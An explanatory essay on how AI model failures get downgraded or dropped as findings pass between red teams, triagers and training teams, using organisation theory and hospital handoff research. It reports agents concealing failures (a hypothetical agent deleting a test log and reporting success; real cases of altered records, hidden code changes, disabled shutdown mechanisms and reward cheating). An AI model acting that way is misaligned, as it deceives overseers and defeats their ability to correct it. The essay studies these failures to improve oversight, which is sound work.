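# What gets lost when discovered model failures are handed between separate teams

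## How a model failure travels from discovery to repair

AI developers find failures by testing their models before release and monitoring them afterwards. A chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, or a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software with little supervision) might delete a folder it should have left alone. At a large developer, the person who notices a failure usually cannot repair it, because other people control what the repair may require, such as access to the training data, weeks of computing time or a decision to delay a release. So one group finds the failure, another judges how serious it is, and a third changes the model or the software around it.

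A *finding* is an observed model failure together with the evidence for it, as its discoverer recorded it. A *handoff* is the point at which responsibility for a finding passes from one person, team or organisation to another. *Triage* takes place between discovery and repair, and means deciding which findings to pursue, in what order, and who will handle them. It involves two judgements that people often confuse. *Severity* is how bad the consequences of a failure are or could be. *Priority* is how soon anyone will work on it, which depends on severity but also on cost, deadlines and capacity. A severe failure can remain a low priority for a month because the only fix is a new training run.

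Some findings concern *alignment failures*, in which a model acts against what its developers or users intend, rather than lacking the ability to do the task. A model that cannot prove a theorem has a capability problem, but if it writes a bad proof, sees the error and presents the proof as checked, it also has an alignment problem. Alignment failures are hard to hand over because the record of what the model did often does not show why it did it.

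### Who finds, who rates and who repairs

Red teams look for failures by playing attackers or difficult users and trying to make the model misbehave. Evaluators run planned tests with set tasks and a scoring rule, often hundreds of times. Automated monitors, many of them AI models, scan transcripts (full records of what a model read, wrote and did) and flag the suspicious ones.

Red-teamers can work in a different part of the company from the people who train the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the public information sheet for one of its models, places them in Google's Trust & Safety organisation, outside the model development team. That team receives "high-level findings" from them, which presumably means summaries more than transcripts. Staff also reviewed the outputs that automated safety tests had flagged, and judged them overwhelmingly to be either false positives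 or "not egregious". The sheet doesn't give separate figures for the two, although a false positive is not a failure and a "not egregious" output may be a real failure of low severity.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a longer chain for repairing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Monitors flagged environments that rewarded cheating, a person judged whether each flag was valid, and the environment's owners made the repair. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags as false positives, leaving flawed environments in training longer than they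 should have been. Anthropic therefore reports losing real findings at its own triage stage, though it gives no rate for these dismissals.

On-call responders are engineers who take turns handling urgent alerts. Their procedures mostly come from ordinary IT, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that these may be inadequate for AI, where it takes expertise just to tell whether a problem is one of security, reliability or safety. Responders who see too many false alarms also stop looking closely. Training teams repair the model itself by changing its data, environments or rewards.

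Outside testers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, specialist contractors, independent researchers, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI systems. METR tests models before release and reviews developers' risk reports, and its staff have spent three weeks at a time attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI for six days, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Outsiders without such access usually send a developer or coordinating body a *flaw report*, a structured account of a model failure.

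Handoffs between organisations can go wrong over simple facts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces three break-ins by the company's models partly to a misunderstanding with a contractor over whether the test machines had internet access.

### The deleted log

Suppose an evaluator asks a coding agent 400 times to fix the same bug in a small program, run the tests, tidy up temporary files and report the result. In 397 runs, the agent either fixes the bug or reports that it failed. In the other three, a test fails, and the agent deletes the log containing the failure message and reports success.

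The example is invented, but similar failures have occurred. METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Anthropic's case studies include one agent that altered records and another that hid a code change. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR surveyed four large developers and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases trying to cover their tracks.

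At this point the evaluator has all 400 transcripts and has read about sixty. She knows the exact model version, the instructions, the tools and the state of the files before each run. In one of the three bad runs, the agent describes the log as clutter in its written reasoning. In another, it mentions that a leftover failure message might worry the user. She has also noticed that the agent leaves the logs alone when the tests pass. This bothers her most, and it appears only in the transcripts of the ordinary runs.

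She fills in a triage form:

- Title: agent deletes log file, misreports test result
- Model: the product name
- Category: file handling
- Frequency: under 1% of runs, intermittent
- Harm so far: none
- Attachment: one transcript

Every line is true. The category is the nearest one on the menu, which has no entry for concealing a failure.

A colleague now has to rate this form along with forty others. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) gives a typical scale, adapted from the system safety standard MIL-STD-882E. Level 1 failures compromise the whole process, and work stops at once. Level 2 failures produce materially incorrect results or miss significant findings, and a human must review the output before anyone relies on it. Level 3 failures produce degraded but usable results, and staff check a sample from time to time. Level 4 failures have minimal impact and can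 wait.

A false report of success looks like Level 2, since it leaves the user believing that broken code works. But "misreports test result, under 1%" is easy to read as Level 3, which calls for periodic sampling instead of involving a human every time. A sample of twenty runs will probably not contain a single deleted log. *Downgrading* means giving a finding a lower severity, or a more harmless category, than its evidence warrants. It has happened twice here, once in the category and once in the level, although nobody was careless or dishonest.

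Eleven days later the form reaches a training engineer, who tries to *reproduce* the failure, which means making it happen again under known conditions. The form doesn't give the model's version number, so the engineer runs the task twenty times on the current model and sees nothing wrong. This is the most likely outcome even if the model has not changed. The engineer closes the case as "cannot reproduce".

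A closed case may mean that someone repaired the failure and checked the repair, or that someone with the authority to do so accepted the risk. It may also mean that the engineer ran out of time or mistook the finding for a duplicate. Ending work on a real failure without repairing it or deciding to accept its risk is *dropping*, and a dropped finding can look identical to a repaired one in a database. Marking a finding "fixed" can mislead even when the engineer does so in good faith. If the engineer blocks the agent from deleting log files, the deletions will stop, but the agent may still report success when tests fail.

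### Evidence, meaning, urgency and owner

The deleted log lost several things between discovery and repair, and it helps to treat them separately because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The most obvious loss is evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator needs to explain an agent's behaviour: logs of every input and output, the model's reasoning, the exact version of the model and its surrounding software, and details of each tool, including any errors it returned. Much of this is kept only for a limited time. They noted that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If the log had vanished from a customer's project instead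 of a test, the transcript might have expired before the engineer opened the case. Other evidence is never entered on the reporting form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI failures. Developers told the researchers that reports need to include the model, its version, the channel the user reached it through and the user's location, but most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

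Teams can hand over every transcript and still lose the explanation of what the model did. The deletions have at least two explanations. The agent may have thought the log was a temporary file, a reading its instructions partly supported, or it may have removed the log to hide its own failure. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating model behaviour, calls a bad action a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent. (This test is stricter than the definition of an alignment failure above, which does not depend on what the model knew.) The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands should be enough for a confused model, but a model bent on subversion will find a way round it.

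Telling the two apart takes work. The same essay describes a coding task in which existing errors blocked the model Kimi K2 Thinking from saving its changes, and in 13% of runs it found a workaround instead of fixing them. The investigators varied the number of errors and found that workarounds were rarer when there were fewer errors, which suggested that the model was avoiding effort. They then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it was cheating might pick the narrower review more often after a workaround, but Kimi never showed this pattern. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong. A report that recorded only the failure's category would omit both the evidence and this uncertainty.

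The essay also lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have innocent explanations. In one case, models that had disabled a shutdown mechanism stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutdown took precedence over the task. These cases give triagers a reason to favour harmless explanations, but that habit will also lead them to misclassify the failures that are not harmless.

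Urgency is the finder's judgement that a particular failure should not wait. It is easily lost in a handoff because it often rests on comparison with other cases, such as the sixty transcripts the evaluator had read, and a form reduces it to a level from 1 to 4. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from cybersecurity, lists keeping a red team informed about the status of disclosure among the duties of the organisation that hosts it. Without such updates, the evaluator, who is best placed to notice a downgrade, never hears of it and cannot dispute it.

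Finally, the finding needs an owner, someone responsible for seeing it through to a repair or a decision. Ezell and colleagues name four parts of a system that may cause an agent's failure: the training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the software that connects the model to its tools. At a large company, these could easily belong to four teams, and each could say in good faith that the deleted log was probably another team's problem. Published procedures sometimes leave out a step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's published safety policy 0% for how it feeds red-team findings into risk modelling. The policy said that red-teamers' early insights help the company identify and implement mitigations, but it did not mention using them to model risk. The company may well do so without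 having published it.

### Hospitals and software as comparisons

Model developers publish little about the findings they downgraded or dropped, so much of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Hospitals and software companies are good sources because both separate the people who notice a problem from the people who rate and repair it, and both have kept records of the process for decades.

A hospital event happened once, to a particular patient, and cannot be rerun. The person rating it can go by whether the patient died, needed another operation, or went home unharmed. The deleted-log failure is a tendency that appears in roughly one run in 133. Anyone with the right model version can try to reproduce it, and in a test it harms no one, so a scale that starts from the harm done would put it at the bottom. Its closest hospital equivalent is the *near miss*, an event that could have caused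 harm but did not, such as a nurse catching the wrong drug before giving it. Hospital records can therefore show how people rate and pass on an account of something they did not see, but they are a poorer guide to failures that exist only as a rate.

Software is a closer comparison in some ways, since engineers can rerun a program and the reports pass through a similar queue. But a software bug usually has a line of code to change, and someone is usually responsible for that line. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, point out that repairing a model may instead mean retraining it, altering its architecture or redefining its purpose. Users often cannot see which version they are using, and after a repair they can no longer reproduce the problem. The source of a failure may also be far from where it appears. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed a model in training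 writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model had picked up the habit in other environments, where the prompt did mention one, so searching the code that contained the notes would not have revealed the cause. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

Rare failures are also harder to triage in a model than in ordinary software, because people expect a model to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of misses may only call for new training data. But they also hold that some behaviour is unacceptable even once, and that distinguishing it from expected mistakes takes case-by-case judgement. Three deleted logs in 400 runs could be ordinary noise or the first sign that the model hides its failures. Someone triaging ordinary software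 seldom has to make that judgement, because a program that deletes its own error log has a bug, however rarely it does so.

Triage is meant to set some findings aside, and most of those may deserve it, so a count of closed cases proves very little about what is lost in handoffs. The evidence has to show whether findings lose supporting evidence, meaning, urgency or an owner because they pass between separate teams, rather than because everyone is overworked or the findings were weak to begin with. It also has to show whether new and hard-to-reproduce alignment failures lose more than familiar failures of the same severity.

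## Why theory predicts loss between teams

Organisation theorists have argued since the 1950s that information gets lost between people even when all of them are competent and honest. Their theories differ on what gets lost and whether the loss requires overwork or self-interest. None of the theories was developed for AI models, and most describe messages moving up and down a hierarchy, so they need some adjustment to apply to handoffs between teams of equal rank.

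### Conclusions that arrive without their evidence

Many scholars regard James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958) as the foundation of the information-processing approach to organisations, according to *The Challenges of March and Simon's Organizations* (2019). The book starts from the premise that nobody can take in all the relevant information or foresee every consequence. As *Artificial Organisations* (2026) summarises the argument, organisations cope by breaking a large problem into smaller ones and distributing them. People then have to work from one another's conclusions.

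March and Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The receiver cannot easily check the conclusion and mostly has to decide how far to trust the sender. In the deleted-log example, the evaluator's doubt about the agent's motive became "file handling", which reads like a plain fact. March and Simon noticed that this gives influence to whoever is closest to the evidence, because everyone further along relies on that person's interpretation. In this example, though, much of the influence went to whoever wrote the list of categories, who had never seen the transcripts.

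Sending everything along would not solve the problem. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) points out that information held somewhere in an organisation may still be unavailable, unintelligible or impractical to use where someone has to make a decision. A triager with forty forms does not have time to read 400 transcripts, and a triage form is meant to replace some of that evidence with a summary. A better form could link to the evidence and state how strong it is. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that decision-makers have to guess how strong the evidence is if nobody tells them. It also notes that some experts hold back their uncertainty because stating it explicitly seems to convey more precision than they have.

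Even when one team records its uncertainty, the next team may not use it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) finds that existing research offers little guidance on how uncertainty in audit records should change review thresholds or deployment conditions. A triager who reads "60% likely to be concealment" may have no rule for how to act on that estimate.

An experiment could test whether absorption causes downgrading. One group of triagers would get the form alone, and another would get the form with the most telling transcripts. If both groups gave the same ratings, the missing evidence would not be the cause.

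### Several handoffs in a row

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson tried to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He assumed that a subordinate carries out only a fraction of what a superior intends, and that the loss compounds at every level. If that fraction is α at each step, then αᵐ of the original intention remains after m steps. Williamson held that this loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' aims.

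The same arithmetic applies to a finding. If three handoffs each keep 80% of the details they receive, then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the details reach the end. At 95% per handoff, about 86% do, and at 60%, about 22%. These per-handoff rates are only illustrations, and the true rate can't be worked out from the formula.

Multiplying the three rates is correct only if each handoff keeps 80% of whatever reaches it. If each handoff, tested separately, would instead preserve 80% of the original finding, the total depends on how much the losses overlap. 80% arrives if all three handoff forms omit the same details, such as the model's version, 51% if the losses are independent, and 40% if each form omits a different fifth. Forms within one company probably have similar gaps, which would make the total loss smaller than multiplying implies.

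Other connections between the losses make it larger. Losing one detail, such as the model's version number, can cost the whole finding. Workload can have a similar effect. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (2016) models a hierarchy in which people make more errors as messages pile up. A person handling x messages gets a share f(x) of them wrong:

f(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^((x − a)/b))

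Here a is the load at which half the messages go wrong, and b sets how sharply errors rise around that point. If a message passed through three people in a row, each at load a, it would arrive intact one time in eight. Every request for clarification is another message, so trying to recover lost details can cause further losses. Clarification is also harder to get when the question has to go through formal channels instead of straight to the expert, according to Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering*.

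In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), a condensed version of the argument in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs assumed that officials act out of self-interest at least part of the time. They distort what they pass upward, and under many common conditions the distortions accumulate. Those at the top may end up with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. The theory covers large organisations whose output has no market price, which excludes most companies. But Downs allowed that a department inside a company could qualify, and an internal red team seems to, since its findings are not sold.

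The disagreement between Williamson and Downs matters for explaining downgrading. Random loss can remove reassuring details as easily as alarming ones, so by itself it would push some ratings up and others down. Ratings would drift consistently downward only if people prefer good news, as Downs thought, or if triagers assume that a report with little detail describes a mild failure.

Downs also argued that duplicate channels and ways around the middle layers are necessary, despite looking inefficient, because they let senior officials check for distortion. Suppose the evaluator also telephones the engineer, and the call preserves 80% of the details independently of the forms. A detail is now lost only if both routes lose it, which happens about 10% of the time (0.49 × 0.2), so about 90% of the details arrive instead of 51%. Unannounced checks could help when the loss comes from people's motives.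 Calvo et al. showed that loss of control need not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when supervisors are monitoring them. However, their result concerns effort, and supervision cannot recover a transcript that nobody saved.

### Precise words for common failures

*Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2007) gives a reason why even a well-designed set of categories can have no category for a rare failure.

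In their model, a salesman hears clients' problems and passes them to an engineer. The two can learn only a limited number of words, K, so a word may have to cover several problems. The engineer hears the word and must then work out which of those problems the client has, which takes longer the more of them there are. If word k comes up with probability pₖ and covers nₖ problems, and sorting through n problems costs d(n), the expected cost of diagnosis is:

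D = p₁d(n₁) + p₂d(n₂) + … + p_K d(n_K)

The best vocabulary makes D as small as possible, and Crémer and colleagues prove that it uses precise words for frequent problems and broad words for rare ones. If a common problem sat under a broad word and a rare one under a narrow word, swapping them would lower D. Each word would cover as many problems as before, but the engineer would do the quick diagnosis more often and the slow one less often.

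Suppose 80% of a team's reports concern crashes, 10% accidental deletions and 10% deletions meant to hide a failure. The menu of categories has room for two entries, and diagnosis takes one unit of effort for each possibility an entry covers. If crashes get one entry and both kinds of deletion share the other, the expected effort is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If deletions meant to hide a failure get their own entry and accidental deletions go in with crashes, it rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The menu that minimizes expected effort therefore merges the two explanations that the evaluator most needed to keep apart.

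This result depends largely on two assumptions. Crémer and colleagues assume that the engineer always finishes the diagnosis, because every client is worth serving. A triager can close the case instead, and then the finding is lost because of a vague word. They also assume that vagueness is equally harmful for every problem. If vagueness about concealment does w times as much harm as vagueness about anything else, the two totals become 1.0 + 0.2w and 1.8 + 0.1w, and concealment should have its own entry once w is above 8. This small extension of their model suggests that the mistake is building menus around how often failures occur, without considering what they could lead to.

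Sharing a menu with other teams widens the gap. Suppose a red team sends 20 reports a month, five of them about concealment, while customer support sends 480 about other things. Concealment makes up a quarter of the red team's reports but 1% of the combined total, and in the model the best common vocabulary is the one that suits the combined total. Partly shared vocabularies are not worthwhile in the model because each extra word takes up some of the engineer's limited memory, although Crémer and colleagues admit that this result is too strong for real organisations. Their alternative is a translator who knows both vocabularies. A translator is worth the salary when imprecision does serious harm, but if the harm is great enough, the teams would do better not to work together at all.

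The same paper opens with a fatal misunderstanding of a kind its model leaves out. On April 14, 1994, US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone aboard. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army did not, so the Army pilots didn't think they were breaking the rules about where aircraft could fly. In the model, both sides agree on what each word covers. AI teams can't assume they agree on what "misalignment" covers, because people define it more or less strictly.

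A message can arrive word for word and still fail. Before Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, officials repeatedly sent the same routine text about the predicted storm surge without conveying what it meant, according to *A textual processing model of risk communication*. More precise categories do not always help. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) discusses a result that vague words can sometimes be more informative than precise ones. If the report form has room for a comment, "It looked deliberate, but I'm not sure" may tell a triager more than any option on the menu.

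### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) described two processes that need no deliberate wrongdoing. *Structural secrecy* means that an organisation's division into units and layers keeps people from knowing what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. *Normalisation of deviance* means that people gradually come to treat an anomaly as normal because it keeps happening without disaster. The standard account of the accident is that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. Many social scientists instead blamed groupthink, in which members of a group put harmony first, and according to *Astronomy* this theory dominated until Vaughan published hers.

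The anomaly was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers tried repeated fixes, the shuttle kept returning from its flights, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Hours before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned that cold could make the seals fail. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature at the coldest previous launch. It was 36°F that morning, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

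Uncertainty absorption and cumulative loss explain little about that evening, because the engineers delivered their warning themselves. But years of safe flights, all in warmer weather, had changed what counted as alarming. One can still hold the managers responsible. They heard the objection from the people who knew the seals best, and a manager who put safety first could have waited for a warmer day without first settling what the data showed.

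Columbia is a better case of information failing to arrive. In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had grown used to it. Three camera sites were placed to capture at least part of the event, but one lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus and one showed only the top of the wing, according to Spaceflight Now. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that engineers worried about the damage asked for satellite images while Columbia was in orbit, and managers refused. Sixteen days after launch, hot gas entered the wing on re-entry and the shuttle broke apart.

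Linda Ham, the head of the mission management team, said she had heard that somebody wanted images and spent much of a day trying to find out who, The New York Times (2003) reported. She asked in the room where middle managers handle engineering problems during a flight, but learned nothing. Her account is hard to reconcile with a simple refusal. If it is accurate, the finding had reached her as a rumour, without its evidence or an owner.

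The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam. The causes it listed included reliance on past success in place of sound engineering, and organisational barriers that blocked critical safety information. It saw the same pattern in both accidents, including "information overlooked or dropped from briefings" (*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*). The board also concluded that the information available during the flight was enough to work out what the foam had done, even without good images. According to the board chairman's testimony to Congress, reported by Furniss, it is unknown whether images would have saved the crew.

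Investigators looked for ignored warnings in both cases because the shuttles were lost, and nobody can tell from two accidents how many tolerated anomalies did no harm. All disaster studies have this weakness. The two cases do show how "no harm so far" can become an argument for safety. If an agent deletes logs in 1% of tests over five releases and nothing bad follows, its developers could easily start calling this a known quirk, although no one has learned anything new about why it happens.

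### How much weight weak evidence deserves

NASA's managers had weak evidence and a long record of safe flights, and it is not irrational to give weight to such a record. A hypothetical example can show where the mistake is.

Suppose severity runs along a scale on which higher is worse. Past failures of a familiar kind average 3, with a variance of 4. A new report gives a severity of 9, but reports contain errors, or noise, which also have a variance. If severities and errors both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the true severity is:

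estimate = 3 + w × (9 − 3), where w = past variance / (past variance + noise variance)

The weight w shows how far the triager should move from the average towards the report.

| Kind of failure and evidence | Past variance | Noise variance | Weight | Estimate | Chance that true severity exceeds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, strong evidence | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 7.8 | 41% |
| Familiar, weak evidence | 4 | 12 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 2% |
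| Unfamiliar, weak evidence | 16 | 12 | 0.57 | 6.4 | 27% |

A triager who cuts a weakly supported 9 to 4.5 has done nothing wrong if the failure is of a familiar kind. For an unfamiliar failure, past cases are a poorer guide and the triager should allow for a wider range. Widening the range to a variance of 16 raises the estimate from the same report to about 6.4. Out of a hundred such reports, about 27 would concern failures above 8, but a triager who wrongly relied on the familiar record would expect only two. The error is treating a new kind of failure as an old one, which is easy to do when the menu has no word for the new kind.

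The wider range can also lower the estimate. A report of severity 1 would give an estimate of 2.5 for a familiar failure and about 1.9 for an unfamiliar one. The rule is also easy to abuse, since a finder who wants attention can call any failure new. A developer would need a test of novelty that does not depend on the finder's enthusiasm, such as whether anyone can point to an earlier case with the same cause.

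Estimates can also fall too far when they pass between teams. Suppose the first team sends its estimate of 4.5 but not the original 9. If the second team treats 4.5 as a fresh, noisy report and applies the same discount, it gets about 3.4, and a third team doing the same gets about 3.1. The formula is sensible, but the later discounts are mistakes because the evidence has not changed since the first estimate. Random loss of detail can also steadily lower estimates of unusually severe failures, because each missing detail makes a report noisier and so pulls the estimate towards the average.

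*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. This counts against the idea that triagers generally dismiss weak reports. It gives more reason to worry that they will underreact to strong ones, such as a new failure backed by hundreds of runs.

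In terms of this calculation, the engineers asked for images of Columbia because better images would have reduced the noise. Similarly, when an estimate is uncertain and the worst outcome is very bad, a triager may do better to spend a day reading more transcripts than to act on the report or close it.

### The case for separate teams

None of this means the person who finds a failure should also rate and repair it. Most reports have to wait or go unaddressed, in AI as in hospitals, which receive more incident reports than they can investigate.

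Specialised teams also get more done. Simon illustrated this in 1962 with two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts. One builds small units that hold together and then joins them, so he loses only the current unit when he is interrupted, while the other has to start the whole watch again. This works when most interactions are within the units, as with a crash in a single tool, but not for an alignment failure with several possible sources. For uncertain tasks that depend on one another, Jay Galbraith recommended lateral links between units, spare capacity or better information systems, as *Artificial Organisations* reports. His advice would connect the teams more closely without merging them.

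The strongest reason for keeping the teams separate is independence. An evaluator who has spent weeks on a failure may start to see it where it isn't, and a training team has reasons to call its own model's failures minor. Raters often disagree about severity, so one person's judgement is an unreliable basis for closing a case. If a finder and a rater each accept 20% of false alarms, and their errors are independent, only 4% of false alarms get past both.

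The same multiplication applies to real failures. If each person also rejects 20% of them, requiring both to accept a case loses 36% of the real failures. Allowing either person to keep a case open cuts that loss to 4% but leaves 36% of the false alarms in the queue. The stricter rule probably suits common, minor bugs. The looser one looks better for failures that are rare and possibly severe, provided someone has time for the extra cases.

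This kind of independence requires the rater to look at the evidence. A rater who sees only the finder's summary will share its omissions, so the second opinion will be worth much less than the calculation assumes. But Landa and Le Bihan found that giving overseers more information can make a hierarchy less effective. Migrow found that a manager who relies on employees with their own interests does best by grouping some together and separating others. A training team with a release date could easily have such a conflict with a red team that wants the release to wait. In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, Deimen and Szalay found that a high risk of extreme events makes people share information less well, which makes handing over the decision more attractive than asking for a report. For an AI developer, that could mean letting the evaluator hold a case open, or even delay a release,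 without first persuading a triager.

Handoffs can also work well. Air traffic controllers pass aircraft to one another all day, and Vaughan (2024) treats their system as a contrasting case that mostly works. Based on Crémer and colleagues' model, one reason may be that controllers hand over similar situations so often that it is worth having a precise word for nearly everything that matters. A triage team may encounter a new kind of alignment failure before anyone has named it.

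## Experiments on passing information along a chain

Williamson's formula gives the total loss over several handoffs, but it requires knowing the loss at each one. Experimenters can measure loss by giving the first person a fixed set of facts and checking which ones reach the last person. Hospitals are a natural place to do this because nurses and doctors hand patients over to the next shift every day.

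### Speech, notes and printed sheets

In 2005, Pothier and colleagues had five nurses pass on the details of 12 fictional patients through five consecutive handoffs. They compared three methods. Friesen, White and Byers, in *Handoffs*, a chapter of a US handbook for nurses, give the share of facts the nurses retained:

| Method | Facts retained over the five handoffs |
|---|---|
| Speech only | 0% to 26% |
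| Speech, with the receiver taking notes | 31% to 58% |
| Speech, with a printed sheet of patient information | 96% to 100% |

When the nurses used speech alone, all the information was lost in two of the five handoffs. They also introduced false facts, which they did not do with the other two methods.

A lost fact is unlikely to reappear later in the chain, so the higher figure in each range is presumably from the first handoff and the lower figure from the last. On that reading, note-taking kept 58% of the facts at the first handoff. If every handoff had kept 58% of what it received, only about 7% would have been left after five, but 31% was, so the later handoffs must have kept around 86% each on average. Perhaps nurses tend to leave the same things out of their notes, so the facts the first nurse writes down are also written down by the others. Or a shorter list may just be easier to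 write down. Either way, the largest share of facts was lost at the first handoff. For an AI developer, that would be the step from the transcripts to the triage form.

The printed sheet's success is not very surprising, because the sheet already contained the patients' information and the nurses mostly had to pass it on. The result is still useful, since it suggests sending the original record along with each new account of it. But a sheet also preserves any gaps in what it records, so in the deleted-log example the training engineer would still receive only the words "file handling".

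Five nurses and 12 invented patients are also a small sample for estimating an exact percentage, and a nurse on a real ward can look at the chart or the patient. Friesen and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Richard that compared 57 real shift reports with the patients' actual condition. The two agreed on 70% of the items. Nurses talking to each other on a ward evidently do much better than nurses in a speech-only chain, but the reports still left out 12% of the items and described another 12% incorrectly.

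Pothier counted the total data points retained, which gives little indication of which ones mattered. Suppose the evaluator's finding consists of five facts: a test failed, the agent deleted the log, it reported success, this happened in three of 400 runs, and the agent leaves the logs alone when the tests pass. A summary with the first four facts scores 80% but omits the one that bothered her most.

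Other experiments measured something closer to dropping. Van Eaton and colleagues (2005) ran a randomised crossover trial of a computerised handoff system with 14 teams of junior doctors at two teaching hospitals. Each team worked both with and without the system, so the researchers could compare the team with itself. According to Friesen and colleagues, the teams missed fewer patients on their rounds when they used the system. A patient whom nobody visits has lost an owner, and a shared list is a fairly direct remedy. But it only works for patients on the list, just as a findings database only protects findings that someone has entered.

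### Unexpected facts and spoken concern

Reports of a new kind of failure often contain facts the receiver does not expect. Dowding (2001), in *Examining the effects that manipulating information given in the change of shift*, tested whether this matters by randomly assigning 48 nurses to hear one of four versions of a taped shift report. The versions differed in whether they covered the last shift or the next one, and in whether the information fitted a *schema*, a nurse's mental template for a typical patient of that kind.

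Whether the information fitted the template affected how accurately the nurses recorded and recalled it. They remembered only 20% to 34% of it, depending on the version. The fit had no significant effect on the quality of the care plans they then wrote, which depended instead on whether the report looked back or ahead. But with only about 12 nurses per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the plans. The report was also on tape, so the nurses couldn't ask about odd details, as they otherwise might have.

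An unexpected detail about a familiar illness is less novel than an agent that hides its failures. The nurses in Dowding's experiment had a template for the illness, even though the detail didn't fit it, while a triager may have no template for concealment. The experiment also stopped after one handoff, so it can't show whether the gap between expected and unexpected facts would widen at the next.

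A finder who cannot explain why something matters can still say that it worries her. Lee, Cumin and colleagues (2014), in *Expressing concern and writing it down*, randomly assigned 157 nurses and nursing students to watch one of four videos of a handoff. All four included the same piece of clinical information. The speaker only stated it in one video, added that she was concerned about it in another, pointed to a written summary in a third, and did both in the fourth. Participants then did a distracting task before answering questions about the handoff.

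Neither addition made a significant difference overall. Among the more experienced nurses, however, the information got through more often when the speaker had expressed concern. Chance often produces subgroup findings like this, although the statistical evidence was strong (P = 0.002). The finding is also plausible, because experienced nurses may have learned when a colleague's worry deserves attention. If it holds up, a comment like "this one bothers me" is more useful on a triage form when an experienced triager will read it.

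The weak result for written notes seems to conflict with Pothier's because the two experiments tested different things. Lee and colleagues tested whether mentioning a written summary helped people remember a fact. Pothier's nurses had the sheet itself and could pass it on.

*ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* provides some evidence that fuller handoffs don't simply overload the listener. In this trial, ambulance crews adopted a standard structure for handing over children to emergency staff. Fifteen minutes after a handoff, doctors remembered an average of 7.6 key items before the change and 8.9 in the trial's final phase. Staff also remembered more when the crews told them more, with a correlation of about 0.4. But these were short reports, each about one patient, and a triager with forty forms may well reach a limit that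 the emergency doctors did not.

### I-PASS

Remembering facts is only useful if it leads to better decisions. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, measured the effect on patients. They introduced a handoff programme called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The name is a reminder of what the junior doctors should cover:

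- Illness severity
- Patient summary
- Action list
- Situation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what could go wrong and what to do then
- Synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back

The doctors also had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer course. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback. The hospitals added the same headings to their written handoff documents, and the program had a logo and posters.

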